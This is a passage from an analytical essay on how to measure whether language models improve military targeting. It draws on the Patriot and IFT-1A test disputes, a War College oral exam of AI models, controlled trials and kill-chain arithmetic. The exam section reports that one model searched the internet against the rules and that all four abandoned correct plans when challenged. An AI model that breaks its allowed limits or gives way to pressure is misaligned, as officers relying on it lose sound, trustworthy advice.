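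The panel thought the flashes were exploding warheads, because a warhead that reaches the ground either explodes or is a dud, and the Army had reported only three duds among the Scuds that Patriot engaged. Stein and colleagues replied that the Army used "dud" only for warheads intact enough to identify, and that others had hit the ground without exploding and left small craters. They also pointed out that a heavy object can flash just from hitting the ground at high speed, as an anti-tank missile with no explosive had done in tests. Viewers can't distinguish the two kinds of flash in footage from uncalibrated news cameras.

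Evidence from Israel makes the panel's reading more likely. Israeli teams examined impact sites soon after each attack, mostly in and around Tel Aviv, so they had far better evidence of what happened on the ground than anyone in Saudi Arabia. The Israeli defence analyst Reuven Pedatzur testified that Israeli officers credited Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps partly damaging two more. Moshe Arens, the wartime defence minister, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one. The Army claimed about six interceptions in Israel, and Stein and colleagues say it relied heavily on Israeli data for that claim.

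Patriot's success rate was probably much lower than 59%, but the public evidence isn't good enough to establish a reliable figure. In 1994 the physicists offered to compare the videos with the Army's classified records for each Scud. The Pentagon declined, saying that another review would not add significantly to what it knew.

### What would the Scuds have done without Patriot?

Even an exact success rate would not show how much Patriot reduced the damage. That also depends on the baseline, which is the damage the same Scuds would have done if nobody had fired at them. Some would have failed anyway. The Army reported four duds, one of which landed in Israel before Patriot arrived there. House investigators found other Scuds that had broken up, failed to explode or only partly burned even though Patriot never engaged them. When the same thing happened to a Scud that a Patriot had been fired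 at, the Army treated it as evidence of a kill.

In his first article on the subject, Postol used Israeli press reports to roughly compare ground damage in Israel before and after Patriot arrived. Damage was greater afterward. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that Patriot made things worse, but Postol argued that it was inconsistent with a 96% success rate.

Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, drew the opposite conclusion from the damage on the ground. He told Congress that more than 30 Scuds had fallen in each of the inhabited areas, and that something must have been stopping them because there was so little catastrophic damage. Patriot might have limited the damage, but so might Iraq's modifications to the missile, which cut its warhead by about two-thirds and made it liable to break up. A before-and-after comparison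 can't separate these causes unless the Scuds, their aim and the people sheltering from them stayed much the same.

The same problem arises with a language model. If analysts using one reject 40 bad targets in a month, they might have rejected most of them without it.

### The 1997 missile-defence sensor test

A flight test in June 1997 led to a lawsuit and two GAO reports, even though a controlled test should avoid many of the problems of a battlefield. Integrated Flight Test 1A, or IFT-1A, tested whether a future interceptor could tell a warhead from decoys. An infrared sensor flew past a mock warhead and a set of decoys in space, without an attempt to hit them. Boeing was the main contractor, and the defence company TRW wrote the software for picking out the warhead.

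Nira Schwartz, an engineer TRW had fired, sued the company. The Los Angeles Times article *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reported that her suit accused TRW of faking work on the project to promote its product. Postol also took up the case.

Boeing and TRW reported that the 1997 missile defense test achieved its main objectives, with some abnormalities in the sensor. According to Fox News' *GAO: 1997 Missile Defense Test Was Flawed*, they called the sensor's performance excellent. Because of sensor malfunctions and other problems, they analysed only about 12 of more than 60 seconds of data. They left out data from near the end of the flight, when the software began to mistake a decoy for the warhead.

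The sensor produced too much electrical noise early in its flight, and a Utah State University laboratory that GAO hired to investigate traced this mainly to the power supply. A faulty power supply is little evidence of whether the software works, so it may be fair to leave out the noisy readings. But early noise doesn't justify leaving out mistakes at the end of the flight. Whether those mistakes mattered depends on when a real interceptor would have had to choose its target, which the contractors could have specified before the flight.

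The Pentagon's main defence was a review by the Phase One Engineering Team, a group of outside scientists who advised the missile-defence programme. The team concluded that TRW's software was well designed and worked properly, and the Missile Defense Agency cited the review when it dismissed the allegations of fraud. But the team had not checked whether the flight data were accurate or whether the software could tell a warhead from a decoy, so its review was useful evidence about the software's design but could not confirm the result of the flight.

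In two 2002 reports, GAO found that the contractors had not immediately disclosed many of the test's problems and limitations, and that nobody had independently verified their claim that the system picked out the warhead. It found no fraud. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) adds that the Pentagon's project office had relied on Boeing to oversee TRW's work. The Justice Department had decided not to join Schwartz's lawsuit.

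The Pentagon and the contractors called the findings irrelevant because the programme had since chosen a different design, from Raytheon. That is a good reply to anyone who used IFT-1A to argue that the newer interceptor would fail, but it does less to explain how the Pentagon had come to accept a result that nobody outside the companies had checked.

Ghosroy (2005) raised GAO's review again in a letter to Howard Berman, one of the two members of Congress who had asked for it, and GAO had to defend its work. GAO denied that it had been quick to conclude that the contractors had disclosed the main results. It said it had first read their reports, met their scientists and heard from Postol and Schwartz.

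### How a success rate can mislead

Much of the Patriot dispute came from changes in what counted as a success. The Army included what it called mission kills, in which a Scud landed outside the defended area or exploded with much less than its full force. It ignored damage from falling fuel tanks, although it had said a Scud's fuel tank could cause significant damage. According to American project officials, the Israelis counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. If a Scud lost its warhead but then dropped a burning fuel tank on a street, the Army could record a success and the Israelis a failure.

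Changing the denominator can alter a rate even more. If the Army was right about its 26 successes, all of the following are correct:

| Out of | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scuds that Patriot should have been able to engage | 44 | 59% |
| Scuds launched | 81 | 32% |
| Patriots fired | 158 | 16% |

The 59% is the fairest measure of how well the defence worked where it was in place. The 32% measures how much of the whole attack it stopped, including Scuds that never threatened a defended area. The 16% matters to whoever has to buy the missiles. Even the 9% is ambiguous, because a published abstract of GAO's report describes it as a share of launches in one sentence, which would mean 14 successes, and as a share of engagements in another, which would mean 4.

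An attempt can also drop out of the denominator if the system fails before firing. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, a Patriot battery had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud approached. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that a software error, which grew the longer the system ran, made it look for the Scud in the wrong place. The battery never fired, and the Scud destroyed an American barracks. A rate based only on Scuds that crews fired at, like the 96%, would leave out this failure. The Army included it in its later figures.

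The argument returned after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Army claimed a perfect record for Patriot. According to *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information objected that the Army's own study listed 23 Iraqi launches and only nine interceptions. Some of the 23 missiles did not need intercepting, including one that exploded soon after launch. The two sides disagreed about which launches to count, and neither figure included the friendly aircraft that Patriots shot down in the same war.

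When nobody has recorded what happened, people rely on memory. Hildreth compared Patriot with the cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. One operator on the ship said he had pressed the correct button a few times, but the ship's recordings showed he had pressed the wrong one 23 times. Officers were also wrong about whether the airliner was climbing or descending. Investigators could correct these trained, honest witnesses only because the ship's radar recorded everything automatically.

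Selective data is easiest to see in IFT-1A, where the contractors excluded the software's late mistakes. The Patriot assessment was also incomplete, because the project manager's briefing omitted how many Patriots the crews had fired and how often they had fired at false targets. House investigators estimated that at least 45% of the Patriots were fired at debris or false targets. Postol and Lewis could only study engagements that television crews happened to film, so their sample wasn't random either. That would be a serious problem if they had claimed to know Patriot's overall success rate, but it matters less for their argument with the Army, which only required them to count failures.

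Good results under scripted conditions may not carry over to a real attack. The Army said that Patriot had passed all its engineering tests against missile targets before the war. But engineers had designed it for Soviet missiles flying at 5,200 to 5,900 feet per second, while Iraq's longer Scuds flew at 6,500 to 7,200 and broke apart in flight. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Assessment* made a similar criticism of the programme that followed IFT-1A. It argued that the programme's early interception tests were too artificial to show much about performance in realistic conditions, though it accepted that this could be appropriate so early in development.

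The people who score engagements may also have an interest in the result. A team of nine officials from the Patriot programme office and related Army offices scored the Gulf War engagements with help from Raytheon, which the Army had paid $520,000 for analysis by April 1992. Hildreth found that when evidence was missing or contradictory, the Army tended to accept whichever source suggested a kill. Even if nobody cheated, a team with no stake in Patriot might have decided some of those cases differently.

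Excluding the manufacturer, Raytheon, altogether would have been a mistake, because its engineers understood the system best and had fixed several of its faults within weeks during the war. Sullivan and colleagues suggested sending technical staff into the field with each new high-technology weapon solely to collect data on its performance. They also said that the programme office and the manufacturer should never be the only ones to judge the results. Stein and colleagues, two of whom worked for Raytheon, agreed.

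## Can benchmarks, demonstrations or users' impressions show uplift?

Operational tests are slow and combat records are often too poor to score, so people usually judge whether a language model helps by quicker evidence. They look at its benchmark scores, watch a demonstration, count its users or ask the users what they think.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests that a claim from a trial should name the AI system, the human outcome it changed, the people involved and what they were compared with. The same standard can be used to check claims based on benchmarks, demonstrations or users' impressions. Most public claims about military language models name the system but leave out the comparison. The guidelines also object to the word "uplift" because it makes improvement sound like the expected result.

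### Benchmarks

A benchmark scores models on the same fixed set of tasks so that researchers can compare them. Few benchmarks concern military work. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* found that the number of benchmarking studies of language models grew from 54 to 8,208 between 2022 and 2025, and that about 2% of the total were on defence topics. Most of the defence studies were about text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity, and very few were about planning or logistics.

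The 2% comes from a simple search of a website where researchers post papers. The search leaves out classified tests and general benchmarks that matter to a military staff, such as tests of reading long documents. A small share would also be enough if it included good tests of the right tasks. CSIS's more serious complaint is that most benchmarks use clean data and clear questions, while a real enemy tries to hide its intentions.

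CSIS proposes two kinds of test. The first would test models as armed forces test junior staff officers, on whether they can interpret a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. This would measure how good the model is, but not what it adds to a staff that already has officers. Measuring that requires the second kind, an uplift study, in which people do the same task with and without AI and researchers measure the time saved, the errors avoided or the reliability of the mission.

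### The Army War College examination

*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes how the college, which educates senior officers, examined four language models much as it examines its students. In February and March 2026, three faculty panels gave the college's oral examination to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. Each panel spoke aloud with all four models, asking two or three questions from the official list of 12 and then impromptu follow-ups. The models had none of the course materials.

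The examiners used the same scoring guide as for students, which gives equal weight to strategic thinking, communication and the integration of ideas from different courses. On the college's scale, where an A+ is worth 4.33, Claude averaged 3.98 (an A), ChatGPT and Grok 3.38 and Gemini 3.28 (all B+). All four passed. ChatGPT's grades included a B−, below the B that students need in every category, but its combined grade was high enough. Six of the eight examiners rated the models' overall performance average or better compared with graduating students.

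The follow-up questions exposed weaknesses that a written test might have missed. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as current and, in one round, searched the internet against the rules. Gemini's answers got worse after 10 or 15 minutes. All four models tended to back down when an examiner challenged them, so they could abandon a correct plan. Boyce and colleagues concluded that such systems were not ready for roles in which leaders depend on them in high-stakes situations.

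All the examiners knew they were grading AI, which could have raised or lowered the grades. Claude was probably the best of the four models at this examination, but the evidence is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. Boyce and colleagues report odds of less than one in a thousand that the differences arose by chance, but their calculation treats every category grade as separate evidence, and grades for the same conversation tend to rise and fall together. Counting panels may be safer. All three ranked Claude first. If the models had been equally good, some model would have come first with all three about 6% of the time (4 × (1/4)³).

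None of this measures uplift, because nobody compared officers who had a model with officers who didn't. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that such a study include at least three conditions: people alone, the AI alone (which the War College tested), and people working with the AI.

A model's performance alone doesn't show how well people would perform with its help. For example, if a staff finds 80 of the 100 flaws in a set of plans and a model working alone also finds 80, those results don't show how many the staff would find using the model.

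| What happens when they work together (invented) | Flaws found | Marginal uplift |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds the same 80 as the staff | 80 | 0 |
| The model finds all 20 that the staff missed, and the staff accepts them | 100 | 20 |
| The model finds nothing new and talks the staff out of 10 real flaws | 70 | −10 |

The model's own score is 80 in every row. A good examination result is also least informative about how much the model would help a staff full of War College graduates, who have passed the same examination and already know much of what it tests. The model might still help them by working faster, or by noticing something they miss when tired. A small headquarters with no such graduates could gain more from it.

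### High test scores and a disappointing trial

A trial in a biology laboratory found a gap between models' benchmark scores and what people achieve with their help. By mid-2025 the leading models were beating experts on several biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models helped 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

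A statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks. Unlike the War College examiners, the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) did so, a difference far too small to show that either group did better. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

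The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real benefit, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%. They also tended to get further through the steps of tasks they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a moderate loss, no effect and a large gain.

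The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores poorly predicted the size of the benefit, but weak evidence about whether there was any benefit. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't recognise wrong answers or didn't know what to ask next. Experienced military planners should be better at both, and their work involves more text and less manual skill. I therefore expect benchmark scores to predict the benefit somewhat better for planning staff, but nobody should rely on that without testing it.

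### Demonstrations

A demonstration can show that a new tool works at least once, which is useful to know, but it reveals little about how often the tool works, because the presenter chooses the task and can rehearse it. If a workflow succeeds 30% of the time, a company that films five independent attempts has an 83% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵).

A demonstration also tends to show the whole system at once. In the Palantir demonstration described earlier, other software had detected the unusual enemy activity before the analyst typed anything to the chatbot, so a viewer might have been impressed mostly by the detection rather than the chatbot.

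The British Army's claims for Asgard, its new targeting network, have the same problem on a larger scale. Asgard links sensors, software and weapons, and the army tried it in an exercise in Estonia in 2025. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, had set a goal of doubling the army's lethality by 2027 and tripling it by 2030, and the army has presented Asgard as a way to meet that goal. The goal is not evidence that Asgard works. The army does not appear to have published a trial in which similar units attempted the same missions with and without Asgard, or a definition of lethality precise enough to check. Even such a trial would measure the effect of the whole network, not of a language model inside it.

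### Counting users

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new ChatGPT service is meant for unclassified work with many documents, in planning, policy, logistics and administration. One example is filling out travel forms.

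Officials have given several figures for the use of GenAI.mil. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the first in June, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The next comes from the website of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, gave two more at a September conference, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the last figure a day later.

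| Source | Figure | What it is said to count |
|---|---|---|
| Michael, June 2026 | 1.5 million | People using AI every day |
| Department of War website | 1.6 million | People who have used the portal |
| Mazol, September 2026 | 1.7 million | People who have used the portal |
| Mazol, September 2026 | About 500,000 | People using it nearly every day |
| Graham, September 2026 | More than 2 million | Users in one week |

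These user figures can't all be right if they count the same thing. The portal can't have had more users in one week than in its whole history, unless use jumped within days or the two figures define a user differently. Michael's 1.5 million daily users are also hard to reconcile with Mazol's half a million three months later. The Department of War mentions "tens of millions of prompts" in the first six months. Even 90 million prompts would average about 56 for each of its 1.6 million users, or roughly two a week. Many people joined partway through and may have used the portal more often than that after joining, but Michael's figure looks more like a count of everyone who had ever logged on than a daily count.

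Better counting would still only measure adoption. Adoption matters because a model can't improve anything if nobody uses it, and half a million people probably wouldn't return to a tool every day if they found it worthless. But they might return because it makes a dull task more pleasant or because their colleagues use it, even if their work doesn't improve. In the biology trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

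The Department of War also reports a result, saying that GenAI.mil has cut many tasks "from months to days". To assess this claim, a reader would need to know which tasks were timed, who timed them, and how much of the original time people spent working rather than waiting for approval. Even if accurate, the claim would provide little evidence about weapons, since saving weeks on a policy document doesn't show that a targeting cell would save any time.

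### Programmers who felt faster

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced programmers could be wrong even about whether AI was saving them time. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used for each one. When AI was allowed, most programmers used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

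Becker and colleagues measured the effect as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without) − 1

The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. If a task takes an hour without AI, they would believe it took 48 minutes with AI when it took about 71.

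The programmers themselves reported how long they spent on each task, and those times contradicted their overall impression. This is a good reason for a military unit to time individual tasks rather than ask crews at the end of an exercise whether the software sped them up.

The 19% figure is no longer a good estimate of AI's effect on programmers. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and published the raw results in February (METR, 2026).

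| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original programmers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on their own they don't prove that AI had started to save time. METR thinks it probably had, and that the true savings were larger than the table shows. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

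A study can miss nearly all of AI's benefit if participants leave out the tasks it helps with most. For example, a programmer might have nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the programmer leaves the long task out of the study, the measured saving is zero.

People still report much larger gains than the experiments have found. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, published in May, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might build an elaborate dashboard for a small project, and a planning staff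 might likewise draft ten courses of action when the commander needs only three.

METR examined seven people who had each given at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in value. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The American official who thought that 20 minutes with Claude at home was worth four hours on government computers was estimating a twelvefold gain, so some doubt about that estimate is reasonable too.

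People who haven't used a tool may be even less reliable judges of whether it helps. During the biology trial, participants without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while participants with the models became less convinced that the models were helping. An officer's enthusiasm for a model the unit doesn't have yet is therefore poor evidence of how much it would help.

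Users' opinions are still worth collecting because users can point out things that timing records might not show, such as a confusing screen, a summary they have stopped trusting or a step they now skip. Surveys are also easy enough to repeat whenever the software changes.

### Newer models may do better

These trials tested models that armed forces would no longer choose. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for future models, and METR's later data suggest that it did not. Hong and colleagues similarly note that newer biology tools make fewer errors and that people are likely to get better at using them. Quoting either trial's main figure as the effect of a language model today would be a mistake.

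But the objection doesn't include a new estimate of the gain. A model that scores higher than its predecessor will probably be more useful, yet the biology trial shows that test scores can be a very poor predictor of the size of the gain. Anyone who claims that the latest model has closed the gap needs a comparison that includes that model.

Comparisons may also get harder to run as models improve. If people depend on AI for most of their work, they will be less willing to join a control group that works without it, and their work will take longer if they do. METR had to rely on volunteers, who could refuse to take part or withhold tasks, but a military commander can order a crew to work without the model for a day and choose the crew's tasks.

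## When does a faster or more accurate planning step make a weapon more effective?

How much a faster or more accurate planning step improves the mission's result depends on how that step fits into the rest of the targeting chain. The simple calculations below use invented numbers to illustrate this for time, throughput and accuracy.

### Saving time

Suppose a process takes 120 minutes from the first report to an approved plan, and staff spend 20 of those minutes drafting. A language model cuts drafting by 90%, to 2 minutes. The whole process then takes 102 minutes, a saving of 15%:

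total time saved = (20 ÷ 120) × 90% = 15%

Even instant drafting would save only 17%, because the other 100 minutes would remain.

The US military's standard cycle for planning air strikes takes 72 hours. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, turning the finished plan into detailed orders takes 6 of those hours, so cutting that time by 90% would shorten the cycle by at most 7.5%. They see larger potential savings in assigning aircraft, crews and weapons to missions, which they think might take a few hours instead of 12–18. But they would use scheduling algorithms like those of delivery companies, so the savings wouldn't count as uplift from a language model. The Air Force has also found that generating a plan is only one of 13 steps.

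The formula assumes that tasks happen one after another. In the air cycle, choosing targets overlaps by 12 hours with matching weapons to them, and shortening a task that runs alongside a longer one may save nothing. Finishing a draft plan 18 minutes earlier also saves no time if the commander still approves it at the same three o'clock meeting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* notes that planners can cut time from the "seams" between stages as well as from the stages themselves. A test should therefore time the whole process rather than add up the savings on each task.

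Staff might also use the 18 minutes they save to check the plan. Planning would then take as long as before, and any benefit would appear as fewer mistakes.

### Raising throughput

When many cases pass through the same steps, the slowest step sets the rate.

| Step (invented) | Targets an hour without language model | With language model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominating targets | 30 | 60 |
| Legal review | 20 | 20 |
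| Available aircraft and munitions | 8 | 8 |
| Whole process | 8 | 8 |

Here the slowest step is short of aircraft, so doubling the target nominations only makes the queue longer. The model could still help indirectly, because commanders with 60 candidates for 8 strikes might choose better ones. Analysts with less to do could also move to another step, but that would help only if the slowest step were short of analysts.

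The slowest step can change during a war. Israel's Gospel system, which is AI but not a language model, nominates targets in Gaza. Former Israeli military chief Aviv Kochavi, quoted in The Jewish Press (2024), said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year there, while the machine produced 100 in a day, half of which the military attacked. The military was then nominating targets faster than it struck them, but it is unclear whether aircraft availability, legal objections or the targets' low value explains why the other half were not attacked. Legal review could also become the slowest step, because military lawyers must sign off on every target even when there are hundreds in a day, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. After October 2023 the military began to run out of targets, and the NZ Herald reports that hundreds of new ones from the Gospel let the bombing continue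 uninterrupted. Faster nomination then helped keep up the rate of strikes, but this is not evidence that the strikes achieved more.

In Libya in 2011, NATO had too few targets and struggled to attack even 20 to 30 a day. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (Hart, 2025) blames this largely on the targeting process, not just a shortage of aircraft. Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal, advises the software company Oracle and wants NATO to buy a new cloud-based targeting system, but the explanation is plausible. A language model that sped up the right part of that process might have helped.

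In the 2026 war with Iran, by contrast, munitions were a more obvious constraint than planning speed. By the count in CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, American forces struck about 14 targets an hour over 39 days. One officer using Maven can reportedly process 80 an hour, so a few such officers could have kept up with the war's average pace. This comparison is rough, because officers also process targets that nobody strikes, and some days were much busier than others. CSIS estimates that American forces may have used over half their prewar stock of four of seven key munitions, although they had enough cheaper bombs to carry on. CFR's *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* says that President Trump reportedly called off a major attack because of a shortage of missile interceptors.

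Speeding up one step can also create a shortage in another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units that find targets faster will quickly run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. Testers can find the step that limits the whole process by recording when each case enters and leaves every step and checking where cases pile up.

### Improving accuracy

If a mission succeeds only when every step succeeds, its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. For three steps with invented chances of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.80:

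before: 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.504

after raising the middle step to 0.77: 0.90 × 0.77 × 0.80 = 0.554

The step and the mission both improve by 10% in relative terms. But the step gains 7 percentage points and the mission only 5, because some of the cases that the better step gets right fail at another step.

Improving one step adds less to a mission's chance of success when the chain is longer. *Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains* (Adams, Kyer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six steps, three with a 0.9 probability of success and three with 0.8. The whole chain succeeds 37% of the time, so raising any one step's probability by 10% of its value would add less than 4 percentage points. The team, which included a member of the Pentagon's operational test office, warns that wrong estimates for the steps could ruin the analysis and suggests replacing early guesses with data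 from tests and operations.

Multiplying figures from separate tests also assumes that the steps fail independently, meaning that a case that is hard for one step is no harder than average for the next. If the steps don't fail independently, the same improvement can have very different effects. Suppose a mission has two steps, each with a 70% success rate, and a language model raises the first to 77%.

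| Which cases fail (invented) | Mission success before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 49% | 54% | 10% |
| Both steps fail on the same cases | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| The steps never fail on the same case | 40% | 47% | 17.5% |

In the middle row the model fixes only cases that the second step then gets wrong, so the mission gains nothing.

Shared errors are especially dangerous when one step is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If an analyst and a lawyer each miss 10% of bad targets independently, only 1% get past both. But if both rely on the same language model's summary and it leaves out a crucial fact, up to 10% could get through. Davis's *Probabilistic Dependencies in Combat Models* describes how older military analyses also wrongly assumed independence, treating several warheads on one missile as separate chances of success although they would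 all fail if the missile did. Davis thought estimates of how well precision strikes would work against an invading army were especially prone to this error.

### Van Roo's estimate for Maven

Ben Van Roo's 2026 essay *Measuring the Machines that Kill* estimates how much a language model adds to Maven's accuracy at each step. Van Roo wrote it after reporters asked him whether Claude was responsible for a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that killed at least 168 people. He thought outdated information about the building was a more likely cause.

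Van Roo worked on projects connected with Maven from 2018 to 2020 and now runs Legion Intelligence, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. He discloses that his company's strategy assumes the software coordinating the models has more lasting value than the models alone. A low estimate of what the model adds suits that strategy. He calls his values "illustrative, not empirical".

| Step | Assumed accuracy without a language model | Points he thinks it adds | Measurement needed, with and without the model |
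|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | 80–85% | 4–7 | Missed objects and false alarms, in cases where the truth is known |
| Locate | 85–90% | 1–2 | Distance between recorded and true positions |
| Filter to lawful targets | 65–75% | 5–10 | Protected sites missed and lawful targets rejected, under the same time limit |
| Prioritise | 75–80% | 4–6 | Rankings scored by independent experts and compared with the existing algorithm's |
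| Assign and fire | 85–95% | About 0 | Whether results here change when earlier steps speed up |

His reasoning is stronger for some steps than others. Filtering involves comparing rules, legal opinions and intelligence reports, which are mostly text, so a language model could well help most there. Assigning and firing use other software. For identification, he relied partly on tests of picking out names and other key terms in documents. He estimated that older specialised software scores 88–92% on these tests and Claude 87–95%. These ranges overlap too much to establish a gain of 4 to 7 points. He found no benchmark of Claude on military targeting, so he adjusted an older model's scores upward. For prioritising, he resolved the uncertainty in the language model's favour.

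Van Roo combined the steps into a total gain of "probably 5-8%", without saying how he weighted them. Multiplying the midpoints of his ranges as a chain gives a rise in accuracy from about 35% to 45%, a gain of 28%. His figure is closer to an average of the gains at each step, which doesn't measure how often the whole chain succeeds.

The 28% isn't reliable either, because it depends on the same guesses and on the assumption that errors are independent. A chain that was right only 35% of the time would also be hard to reconcile with his view that Maven was already good before Claude. Perhaps his baselines are too low, or later steps correct some earlier mistakes.

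*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) made a similar calculation for cyberattacks. It multiplied estimates for each phase of an AI-assisted attack and got an 8.4% chance of success. Evidence from complete attacks suggested 60%, about seven times as much, and the discrepancy remains unexplained. Step-by-step estimates for Maven also need checking against evidence from the whole process.

In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, Van Roo used the 5–8% rise in accuracy to estimate how many civilian casualties a language model might prevent. He assumed 30 to 50 incidents per 1,000 targeting decisions and cut that number by 5–8%, which gave about 2 to 4 fewer incidents. But the percentage rise in accuracy differs from the percentage fall in errors. Going from 70 right answers in 100 to 75 is a 7% rise in right answers and a 17% fall in wrong ones. If incidents also fell by 17%, the model might prevent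 5 to 8 of them, or it might prevent none if the mistakes it catches are not the ones that harm civilians.

Van Roo says the estimate needs validation and proposes rerunning old target files with and without a language model. The results could replace several of his guesses. He also accepts that fewer casualties per strike might lead leaders to order more strikes, so someone would also have to count total casualties.

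### When speed matters in itself

If targets move, the 15% time saving in the first example could increase the number of targets forces have a chance to hit by more than 15%. Suppose that out of 100 targets, 40 leave within 102 minutes, 10 more leave before 120 minutes, and 50 stay longer. The faster process gives forces a chance to hit 60 targets instead of 50, a gain of 20%. If every target stayed for days, or left within an hour, the same saving would add nothing.

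Marzolf's *Time Critical Targeting* describes how US Air Force aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War and over Serbia in 1999 could not strike newly spotted targets before they went back into hiding.

In *Calculating the Probability of Successfully Executing the Kill Chain to Analyze Hypersonics*, Rice (2022) calculated the probability that every step from finding a target to engaging it finishes before the opportunity passes. In Rice's example, the steps together take 9 minutes on average, including 3 to find the target.

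| How long the opportunity lasts | Added chance of success per minute saved in finding the target (for small savings) |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.3 points |
| 10 minutes | 8.2 points |
| 24 minutes | 0.8 points |

Saving time helps most when the process takes about as long as the opportunity lasts. Rice also found that when opportunities are short, saving a second on the fastest step can help more than saving a second on the slowest. The slowest step can still be the better one to improve, because there is more time to save there. With a 6-minute opportunity, cutting the slowest step by 10% adds about 1.7 points, compared with about 0.5 for the same percentage cut to the fastest.

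Nobody knows exactly how long a target will stay exposed, so *Modeling Kill Chains Probabilistically* (2020) treats that time as uncertain too and estimates the benefit of speeding up each step.

Speed can also matter for targets that never move, because commanders change their minds. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks was frustrated at waiting three or four days to strike targets that had suddenly become important. The military keeps a few aircraft ready for urgent targets, but not enough for dozens at once. Faster planning would help only if the new plan could also use aircraft from other missions.

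Opponents react to faster attacks, perhaps by hiding sooner or moving more often. Mesic and Hamilton (2004) used game theory to study such choices, because the success of attacks on fleeting targets often depends on what the enemy decides. If the enemy hides better, the number of successful strikes might not rise. The faster force may still gain a benefit that counting strikes would miss, since an air-defence crew that keeps its radar off to avoid attack is less able to shoot down aircraft.

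A test would need targets that stay exposed for realistic lengths of time, and enough aircraft or artillery to act on an earlier decision, to show that speed helps. Testers would count how many valid targets each side correctly engaged before the targets left, and how many wrong targets it engaged, since a hurried crew might make more mistakes. The people playing the enemy should be free to change their tactics, and the test should last long enough for them to learn how quickly they need to hide.

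## How would a trial isolate the language model's contribution?

In the mid-1990s the US Air Force measured the effect of adding one component to fighter aircraft that already worked. At Congress's request, its F-15s flew more than 12,000 sorties in mock air battles. Some had Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot the aircraft that other friendly aircraft have detected. The rest had only voice radio. *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues, 2005) describes the two forces as otherwise identical.

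| | Enemy aircraft "shot down" per friendly loss, voice only | With Link 16 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 |

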